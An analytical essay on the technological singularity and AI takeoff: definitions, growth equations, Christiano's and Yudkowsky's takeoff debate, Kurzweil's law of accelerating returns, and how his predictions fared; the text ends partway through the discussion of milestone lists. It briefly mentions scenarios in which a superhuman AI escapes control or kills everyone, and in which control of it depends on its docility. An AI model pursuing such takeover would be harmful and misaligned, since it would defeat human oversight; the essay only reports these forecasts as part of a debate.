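# Accelerating returns, the technological singularity, and the claim that a takeoff has already begun

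## What "singularity" and "takeoff" mean, and the debate around 2020

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technological change becomes so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. People who expect one usually argue from the past that tools help to make better tools, so progress speeds up, and that if it keeps speeding up, it will eventually break with ordinary history. Most of them now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause this break, and they use "takeoff" for the period in which AI's effects go from modest to transformative. The two main questions are whether accelerating progress leads to such a break and whether the break has already begun. Both are hard to answer because writers have used "singularity" for at least nine different ideas, some of which contradict each other.

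### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician who had died the year before. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a one-sentence paraphrase in a long memoir, and it does not mention superhuman machines.

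In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. His argument describes a loop but leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last and how long each round would take.

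The present use of "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI, from large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the brain. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. He thought von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind, which would yield only a glut of technical riches. He also wrote that if the singularity failed to happen, hardware performance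 would level off early in the 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the design work needed to keep improving it.

In a talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he took the word "singularity" from mathematics in the sense of a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics in the sense of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. Critics have sometimes dismissed the technological singularity as unphysical because mathematicians associate the word with a point where a function goes to infinity. Vinge rejected that reading, since nothing has to become infinite in the sense he meant. Some growth equations do have a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which the growing quantity goes to infinity, but someone can expect a technological singularity without believing in any of those equations.

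### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007 people used "singularity" in so many senses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, sorted them into three schools in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He identified a modest core claim and a strong claim for each school.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. It argues that they expect too little, because each advance in technology speeds up the next. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

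Vinge's event horizon school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once something smarter is producing it, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong form of the claim is that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, one has to play as well as Deep Blue.

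The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim compares this loop to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to ten in all before the process dies out, but if it is 1.1, the process keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

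Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts both of the other schools. The event horizon school holds that nobody can make such predictions, and the intelligence explosion school holds that progress would by then be much faster than Moore's law implies. A smooth curve on a chart of chip prices is therefore poor evidence for an intelligence explosion, although popular accounts often present it as evidence for one.

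Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings of "singularity" and their proponents in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Besides the ideas of the three schools, the list includes technology that speeds up the making of better technology, whether or not intelligence rises; the emergence of superintelligence, whether fast or slow; a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined into animals; and a crisis in which growing interconnection makes society unstable. Some writers meant the inflexion point of a single large S-curve, when change stops speeding up and starts to slow down. The ninth meaning is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg noted few people, if any, find plausible. Writers also differ on whether the change would happen in one small group or across the whole economy, and whether it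 would be an event or a long process.

One of his examples shows how much the meanings can differ. In it, machine ability rises by one point a year from zero, and all humans fall between 90 and 100 on the same scale. Every machine looks stupid for ninety years, and then machines pass through the entire human range in a decade. Observers would be shocked, and superintelligence would follow, even though machine ability had risen at a constant rate throughout.

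After several years of organising conference sessions and a volume of essays on the topic, Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of the century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. His conclusion covers only the accounts he considers careful. Defining the singularity as an inflexion point does not require superintelligence, and Eden himself discussed the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies that the next step would matter more than earlier ones. It seems safer to treat the three ingredients as separate claims with separate evidence. Sandberg similarly argued that historical data can bear on a large-scale process already under way, but can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

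### Four laws of growth

Arguments about acceleration are about the shape of a curve, and nearly all of them involve one or more of four shapes. Let X be the size of something that grows, such as an economy or a stock of knowledge, and X′ the amount it gains per year. The doubling time is how long X takes to double.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate g, so X′ = gX. The solution is X = X₀e^(gt), where X₀ is the starting size. The doubling time is ln 2/g however large X becomes, which is about ten years at 7 per cent a year.

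In double-exponential growth the percentage rate itself rises exponentially: X′ = g·e^(kt)·X. Doubling times shrink, but X is finite at every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate of X rises as a power of X. The equation is X′ = gX^φ, with φ greater than 1. When φ is 2, the solution is X = C/(T − t), which goes to infinity at the finite date T. Hyperbolic growth is the only one of the four laws that contains a mathematical singularity.

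Logistic growth, the S-curve, follows the equation X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is the ceiling. Growth looks exponential while X is small, is fastest when X reaches half of K, and then flattens out.

A small example shows how the first three differ. Let X start at 1 and take ten years to double. If every later doubling also takes ten years, X reaches 4 in year 20, passes 1,000 in year 100, and keeps doubling forever. Under hyperbolic growth with φ = 2, each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before: 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. Five doublings are over by year 19.4, and the tenth takes about a week. The running total approaches 20 years but never reaches it, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 20, and the equation gives no value for year 20 itself.

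Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee that a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date. A double-exponential curve can have a first doubling of 10 years and a second of 5, but its next doublings take about 3.4 and 2.5 years. They shrink more and more slowly, so the total time has no limit. Ten doublings take about 30 years and a hundred take about 53. This curve and one that reaches infinity in year 20 can both stand at 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 10 and 15, so somebody with only those three measurements could not tell whether growth would reach infinity in five years or never.

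| Law | Doubling times | X in year 20, if X starts at 1 and first doubles in about 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant | 4 |
| Double-exponential (second doubling in 5 years) | shrink, with no limit to their sum | about 12 |
| Hyperbolic (φ = 2) | shrink, with a finite sum | no value: infinity at year 20 |
| Logistic (ceiling of 100) | lengthen | 3.9 |

The logistic row shows that early logistic growth can be hard to distinguish from exponential growth. In year 20 the two curves differ by 3 per cent, which is less than the error in most historical data. By year 100 the logistic curve is at 91 and the exponential at 1,024.

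Sandberg pointed out that feedback produces a mathematical singularity whenever φ is above 1. He called it the most solid finding of his survey that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. But the timing depends heavily on φ. If growth starts at 5 per cent a year, the singularity is 20 years away with φ = 2, 200 years away with φ = 1.1, and 2,000 years away with φ = 1.01. Showing that returns increase is therefore not enough to show that a singularity will happen soon.

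Economists have often taken the infinity as a reason to reject the equation. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg discusses, required that a plausible path of knowledge neither reach infinity in finite time nor start from zero at a finite date in the past. Only exponential growth (φ = 1) meets both conditions. Sandberg replied that no such model has to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also yields infinities, and physicists interpret them as places where the theory stops applying. A hyperbolic curve may describe growth well for centuries and fail near its end, when something the model left out becomes important. Sandberg's argument seems the better one, but it also weakens the case for a singularity. If the equation fails before the date it gives, it cannot be used to predict what happens on that date, and growth may just as well slow down.

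### Slow and fast takeoff

Early definitions of takeoff specified little more than its duration. In the 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might last less than 100 hours and arrive without obvious precursors. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Measuring a takeoff's duration also requires defining when it starts and what counts as its end.

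Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a test that statisticians could in principle apply. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth, in four years at 19 per cent, and in one year at 100 per cent. People who find the word "slow" reassuring have therefore misunderstood Christiano, because even his slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has known.

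Christiano argued that a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would affect the economy almost as much, so the lesser version should come first and show up in economic output. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern. He thought the best counterargument was the comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains resemble human ones but who have almost no technology. If the last step to powerful AI is like the step from chimpanzees to humans, the lesser version will be nearly useless. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for inventing things, whereas AI developers select their systems for usefulness at every stage. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In their later debate, he said he mainly expected economic growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until a superhuman system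 killed everyone.

The economic record gives Christiano some support. Kokotajlo, for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of gross world product (the value of all goods and services produced worldwide in a year) for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period up to four times as long. He found two exceptions of this kind. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably made a similar jump between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Since 3000 BC, even during the industrial revolution, growth has always passed through an intermediate doubling before reaching a much faster one. However, the figures for the two exceptions are little better than guesses, and both exceptions concern the kind of event people compare AI to, a new basis for the whole economy.

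*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* also objects to measuring takeoff by world output, because AI could improve gradually and still have no visible effect on output until late. Suppose that AI produces 0.1 per cent of world output, that AI's output quadruples smoothly every year, and that everything else grows at 3 per cent. Total output goes from 100 to 103, 108, 116, 138, 218 and 529 in successive years. The first one-year doubling begins about four and a half years in, when output is only 1.7 times what it was four years earlier. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though the technology advanced at a steady rate. The test measures when AI shows up in the economy, and people who worry about losing control of AI may care more about what happens before that.

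### Why 2020

A small circle of people had discussed these arguments for years when several events made them pressing. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor and built in much the same way. Given a few examples in its input, it could attempt tasks it hadn't been specially trained for. Some observers thought this suggested that increasing size alone might greatly advance AI. One argument about general intelligence starts from how well the model predicted text.

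*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), published on 15 June, fitted a growth model to twelve thousand years of gross world product and brought the hyperbolic curve back into discussion. Roodman wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how urgently to spend money on the risks of AI. That September his colleague Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. According to Open Philanthropy's later summary, she defined transformative AI as AI that drives world output to grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. She thought it about 80 per cent likely by 2100. The lower end of her range is almost exactly Christiano's four-year doubling, so forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive and disputes about how fast takeoff would be now used much the same measure.

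Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speeds at length in the autumn of 2021 without reaching agreement, although their positions were closer than their labels suggest. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. A few months earlier, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) had asked whether world output might grow by more than 30 per cent a year before 2100. It began with two historical records. Output per person in the leading economies has grown exponentially, at a constant rate, for 150 years, while the growth of the world economy has sped up a great deal over the last 10,000 years. Whether a forecaster expects the next century to resemble the last one therefore depends on which record they extend.

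## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and its record

Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast mainly on how much computation a dollar buys and on a theory of why that amount keeps rising, rather than on either of these economic records. He traces that growth back to the electromechanical calculators of the early twentieth century. He named the theory the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), elaborated it in a 2001 essay and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). For that book's fifteenth anniversary he reissued, under the title *celebrating*, several essays that restate it (Kurzweil, 2020). He predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045, two dates that people still argue about.

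### From better tools to 2045

Kurzweil's first premise is that evolution uses the products of one stage to make the next. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution because it does the same. DNA gave living things a way to record designs that worked, and evolution then sped up. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2001 they used existing computers to work out many of the details of new ones. Kurzweil takes this premise to mean that any evolutionary process improves exponentially.

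Kurzweil's second premise is that when a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself goes up. As evidence, he says that computing per dollar doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years around 1950, and about every year when he was writing. The last figure combines the doubling of transistors per chip every two years with the doubling of chip speed over the same period. Together they quadrupled a chip's power in two years, which is one doubling a year.

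Kurzweil's argument also depends on the trend continuing past the limits of any particular kind of hardware. He expected progress to follow a chain of S-curves, with a new method taking over whenever an old one was exhausted, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. He counted the shrinking of transistors on flat chips as the fifth method and thought three-dimensional molecular computing would be the sixth.

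To turn hardware trends into dates, Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing by about 2021. He accepted that without the right software such a machine would only be a very fast calculator, but he expected the software to come from studying the brain. Because brain scanners were also improving exponentially, he predicted that within thirty years researchers would have mathematical models of every brain region and could run them on computers. He settled on 2029, and bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass as human by then. He expected machine intelligence to keep growing exponentially while biological intelligence stayed the same, and predicted that by 2045 people would have merged with their machines and become vastly more intelligent.

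He supported the first date with a second calculation. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second and that all the world's machines around 2001 performed a millionth of that. He expected machines to overtake people around 2030. Closing the gap by then would take about twenty doublings, or one every year and a half, which is slower than the rate he thought computing had already reached.

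The evidence for these steps varies. People can measure computing per dollar, but the general law is about what Kurzweil calls "order", meaning information that fits a purpose. He stresses that more information or complexity does not always mean more order. He offers no unit for order, so nobody can check whether it grows exponentially. His 2029 forecast depends on the computing trend continuing and the software being developed, not on the general law.

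### Why the curve never reaches infinity

Let A be the computing power a dollar buys. If better computers speed up the design of computers in proportion to their power, then A′ = gA, so this first premise alone gives only ordinary exponential growth. If resources also grow exponentially, the growth rate rises with them, and the equation becomes A′ = g·e^(kt)·A, the double-exponential law.

The same law has a shorter form. With suitable units for A, solving the equation gives ln A = (g/k)·e^(kt), so the growth rate g·e^(kt) equals k ln A. Substituting this back gives

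A′ = kA ln A.

Under Kurzweil's law, A grows at a rate proportional to A log A. In hyperbolic growth, the rate is proportional to A raised to a power greater than one, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. When A rises from a thousand to a million, its logarithm doubles, so the percentage growth rate under Kurzweil's law also doubles. Under hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, the percentage rate would rise a thousandfold. Kurzweil's law has A taking the same time to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. Because each squaring takes equally long, A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

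Kurzweil's figures show how much the second exponential matters. If the doubling time fell from three years to one over the twentieth century, the growth rate tripled. If the rate triples again in the twenty-first, the doubling time will be about seven months in 2045 and four months in 2100. Computing per dollar would double about 58 times between 2000 and 2045, compared with 45 times if the doubling time stayed at one year. The extra doublings would make computing per dollar in 2045 more than 9,000 times higher, but still finite.

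However, three rounded figures cannot establish whether growth is double-exponential or hyperbolic. Doubling times of 3, 2 and 1 years in 1900, 1950 and 2000 lie on a straight line that reaches zero in 2050, as they would under hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil's numbers therefore fit a curve with a mathematical singularity in 2050 slightly better than they fit his own double-exponential law, but they are too weak a basis for predicting a singularity in that year.

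Kurzweil says he doesn't mean a literal infinity by "singularity". The writer Kevin Kelly had objected that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, so no point on it can be singled out as a singularity. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that the curve is smooth. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where density is finite but an outside observer can hardly see further in. He also gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Only a few thousand scientists cared when it grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, but the same three doublings a decade later, from 10 million to 80 million, changed the world. This seems a fair answer to Kelly, but it means that the 2045 date depends on Kurzweil's judgment of how much computing would be enough to transform human life, and can't be derived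 from the equation alone.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

In the best-known sentence of the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote about progress in general, predicting that the twenty-first century would bring "more like 20,000 years of progress (at today's rate)" rather than a hundred. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes this sentence.

He reached the number by assuming that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years. If the world makes one year of progress per year in 2000, the rate is 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. The same method gives 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) for the twentieth century, which is almost exactly the 20 years that Kurzweil assigns to it. Letting the rate rise smoothly within each decade lowers the totals to about 14,800 and 14 years. Either way,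 the total for the twenty-first century is 1,024 times that for the twentieth, which is why he says it will see about a thousand times as much technological change.

This estimate depends on the assumption that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If it doubled every twenty years, the century would contain about 890 years of progress, and if it doubled every forty, about 270. Kurzweil supports the ten-year figure with the time that inventions take to spread, which was about a century for the printing press but only a few years for mobile phones and the web. This is evidence of how quickly people adopt new products, not how quickly inventors produce important ones.

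The assumption looks doubtful when applied to the past. If the rate of progress rose 1,024-fold between 1900 and 2000, the nineteenth century, with its railways, telegraphs and anaesthetics, produced at most five weeks of progress at the rate of 2000. Chip performance may grow that way, but technology's effect on people's lives surely doesn't.

In an essay he wrote at age 53, so around 2001, Kurzweil said that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the whole twentieth century. That period is nearly over. Progress has no unit, so nobody can measure the result exactly. Still, the twentieth century brought most people in rich countries electricity, antibiotics, cars and air travel, and it is hard to find four times as much change since 2001 outside computing and communications. The same essay predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year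 every year. This more precise forecast clearly failed, since life expectancy in rich countries has risen by a few months a year at best.

### How the dated predictions turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made many predictions about life in 2009, 2019 and later, and several people have since graded them. Most people who write about the far future avoid predictions that others could check.

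Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 himself. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, reported the results in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Of 108 predictions, Kurzweil considered 89 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct" because they would come true within a few years, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off, and 1 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives a success rate of 94 per cent.

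Outside graders were much less generous. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same material into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A colleague recruited a second group of volunteers through the website Youtopia, who rated the predictions separately and gave lower marks than the first group.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions. He divided Kurzweil's text into 105 statements and received 3,078 judgements from 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement. He told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19 and how specific or trivial a prediction was (*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*). According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per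 cent false, and could not decide on 10 per cent.

| Target year | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% | 6%, half of it "partially correct" |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 67% |

Part of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment of his predictions and everyone else's comes from how he reads his own words. He had predicted that eyeglass displays would project images into people's eyes. When a blogger questioned this, he replied that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had said that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he insisted that they were. Rennie, however, cited a market survey that put them at about 6 per cent of the non-memory market even by 2015. He complained that predictions open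 to this much interpretation can hardly fail.

The percentages also depend on where a grader divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the 2009 volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed prediction about roads scored 50 per cent. Nobody knows what an average forecaster would have scored on the same list. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance because many of the predictions were so specific, and he suspected that most people's forecasts from 1999 would have done a lot worse. I. J. Good's and Vinge's dates show how easily this kind of forecast goes wrong. The volunteers' scores suggest that Kurzweil knew a lot about technology, but they seem too low to justify trusting a date just because he gives it.

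The 34 volunteers agreed perfectly on five of the 2019 predictions, all of which concerned virtual reality and were rated false. They included phone calls with three-dimensional images projected through eyewear, and artificial touch so convincing that many people would prefer it to meeting in person. The two best-rated predictions were about society: that an underclass would still exist, and that people would use very strong encryption while databases recorded nearly everything they did. A reader of Armstrong's earlier assessment observed in 2020 that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. Kurzweil had expected wide use of neural networks, speech recognition and automatic translation when the methods of the day gave little reason to.

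The most important of the hardware misses was carbon nanotube chips, which Kurzweil expected to be widespread by 2019 and to keep the trend going after flat chips reached their limits. A subheading in the 2005 book calls nanotubes "still the best bet" for the next kind of computing, but in 2020 chipmakers were still using silicon. Computing has become much cheaper without nanotubes, so the miss doesn't refute the law, but it does show that Kurzweil could not tell in advance what would sustain the trend.

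Kurzweil's failed virtual-reality predictions were about what people buy and use, whereas the law is about what computing costs. Cheap computing was necessary for the products he described, but not sufficient. He also predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019, although the technology had been ready for years, and arguably true for a while in 2020, when people switched because of the pandemic.

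Some of Kurzweil's defenders argue that he is right about what will happen and wrong only about when. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he says. If everything does take twice as long, the human-level AI that Kurzweil predicted in 1999 would arrive in 2059 instead of 2029.

### The 2029 date in 2026

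Kurzweil has hardly moved his dates. His first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), predicted that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050, and around 2001 he said he had basically kept to that range. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he again gave 2045 as the year by which people could multiply their intelligence many millions of times. He kept both 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel to his 2005 book. He had announced the sequel for 2022 and published it in 2024.

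In 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers told Kurzweil that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do what he expected by 2029. With three years to go, the date looks far less eccentric than it did then. Machines that converse fluently, which his critics thought were decades away, are now everyday products. Whether his prediction comes true still depends largely on the test, since passing as human in conversation is easier than doing every kind of work people do, and a machine could do the first years before the second.

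But AI did not develop the way Kurzweil described. In 2006 he expected researchers to work out the principles of several hundred brain regions within about twenty years, or by about now, and they have not come close. The systems that made 2029 seem plausible learned mostly from huge amounts of text. Kurzweil had allowed for something like this. He wrote that the brain was not the only possible source of intelligent algorithms, and that his analysis of it served as a kind of existence proof. He was also right that cheap computing would matter enormously, because nobody could have trained these systems on the hardware of 2001. If a machine passes his test by 2029, he will deserve credit for the date and for predicting the importance of hardware, but much less for his account of where the software would come from.

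### The complexity brake

The best-known objection to the 2045 date concerns software. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made it in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, and saw no sign of one.

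Allen and Greaves argue that a "complexity brake" slows neuroscience. The closer neuroscientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so the subject gets harder as they learn more. Kurzweil's first premise is that each discovery is a tool for making the next one. Allen and Greaves reply that each discovery also uncovers new problems, and if the problems grow as fast as the tools improve, science advances at a steady pace or slows down. Exponentially better scanners would then produce exponentially more data without speeding up understanding.

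Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he parodied, since he cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. Kurzweil's main answer to objections of this kind is that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself. The design is in the genome, which holds about 800 million bytes, much of it repetition, with one sequence occurring some 300,000 times. He estimated that the genome could be compressed to 23 million bytes, and later gave a range of 30 to 100 million. By this reckoning the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, because the genome specifies a growth process that involves much randomness, and experience then strengthens some connections and eliminates others. A few tens of millions of bytes is the size of an ordinary computer program, which engineers can handle.

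This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the brain's trillions of details all need separate explanations. It is weaker against Allen and Greaves, whose argument was about how long it takes to understand the brain. A short description can be very hard to understand, and the genome produces a brain only with a living cell, a body and years of experience, none of which the 23 million bytes include. So far neuroscience has gone roughly as Allen and Greaves expected. Their conclusion about AI looks much less secure, because progress came through the last of their three routes, building something from scratch, and the brain's complexity did little to slow it.

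### Trend or destiny

Other critics object that Kurzweil turns a description of the past into a claim about what must happen. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace how a reflection on computer hardware became a story about the purpose of the universe. Kurzweil extends his law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence fills the cosmos. In his essays he calls ever faster progress "part of our destiny and part of the destiny of evolution".

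Fisher and Severini, who work on politics at Georgetown University, distinguish this strong position from a weaker one that they find in Bostrom. He argued in 2009 that a radical transformation was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible, but that nobody could guarantee either condition. Evidence can count against the weaker position but not the strong one, because whoever holds the strong one can treat any slowdown as a pause on the way to a fixed end.

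The American historian Henry Adams proposed an earlier law of this kind in 1904. He based his "Law of Acceleration" on how quickly the world's coal production was doubling. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had real data, and growth in his time was accelerating, but the date he predicted has passed.

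Kurzweil had answered part of this charge in 2006, when he objected to someone else's extension of his milestone chart. He said that a trend can be extended only if it forms a straight line on a chart with ordinary time on one axis and a logarithmic scale on the other, and only after checking that technologies exist to carry it further and will not reach their limits. This is sensible, and it is why he wrote at such length about future kinds of computing. But it also makes his forecast conditional on engineering that may fail, as nanotube chips did, so the forecast does not justify words like "destiny".

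Kurzweil also has an argument for inevitability that involves no cosmic purpose. He says that advanced AI will result from thousands of small steps, each the next version of some company's product. A company that refused to take its next step would go out of business, he argues, and society will not give up cures for disease out of fear that terrorists might misuse the same knowledge. He compared ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water flows around, and claimed that they had not held up any biological technology for even a week. That claim was too strong, since the United States government restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells from 2001 to 2009. But his general point about competition is reasonable, and it is an ordinary claim about incentives, which governments could change.

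Fisher and Severini find the same belief among people who now run AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the coming change unstoppable. Fisher and Severini argue that such beliefs reinforce themselves, because anyone who is certain that transformative AI is coming has a reason to build it before somebody else does. In a subsection of his book, Kurzweil asks whether Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. If it was, computing became cheaper partly because companies spent whatever it took to keep up with the predicted pace, and the trend is a poor guide to what would happen if they or their governments decided to spend less.

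## Milestones that come closer together

Computer prices cover only about a century, so Kurzweil also used lists of turning points in the history of life and technology to argue that acceleration is much older. A typical list runs from the origin of life through language, farming, writing and printing to the computer. The gaps between its entries shrink from billions of years to decades. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, the gaps add up to a finite time, so the list implies a date by which infinitely many turning points would have happened. The two best-known calculations of this date give 2027 and 2029.

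### From shrinking gaps to a date

Let the first gap last T years, and let every later gap be q times as long as the one before it, where q is less than 1. The total time is

S = T + qT + q²T + q³T + …

Multiplying both sides by q gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from S leaves S − qS = T, so

S = T/(1 − q).

Suppose the first event happens in year 0, the first gap is 1,000 years, and the ratio q is 1/2. The next events come in 1000, 1500, 1750 and 1875, and the series ends in 2000. If q were 0.6, it would end in 2500, and if q were 0.4, in 1667. The end date is less sensitive to q when the calculation starts from a later event. Starting from 1875, when the next gap is 62.5 years, a q of 0.6 gives 2031 and a q of 0.4 gives 1979. The most recent gaps therefore largely determine the end date, even if the list covers billions of years.

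The ratio also has to stay roughly constant. If it rises toward 1, the gaps can keep shrinking while their total grows without limit, so the milestones never converge on a date. The doubling times of a double-exponential curve shrink in this way.

With a constant ratio, the gap after each event is always the same share, 1 − q, of the time left before the end. If D is the end date, the number of events per year at time t is therefore

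y = C/(D − t), where C = 1/(1 − q).

The number of events per year grows hyperbolically, with a mathematical singularity at D. The gaps shrink exponentially from one event to the next, which may be why Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential. The total number of events rises much more slowly than the rate. When q is 1/2, three or four events happen between 2,000 and 200 years before D, and three or four more between two years and ten weeks before it.

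### Two lists and two dates

The list that most people use comes from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected thirteen sets of milestones from sources that included a book by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History and a private communication from the biochemist Paul Boyer. In 2003 he published a combined list, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, dated to 1995.

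Modis assumed that all his milestones were equally important. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that he then calculated an event's complexity by dividing its importance by the time until the next event. Complexity therefore had to rise as the gaps shrank, because he calculated it from the gaps instead of measuring it separately.

Kurzweil plotted this list on a log-log chart, where each step along either axis is a tenfold increase. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. The points lie close to a straight line. Another of his charts combines fifteen lists and looks similar, but Modis compiled two of the fifteen and had used most of the other thirteen as sources.

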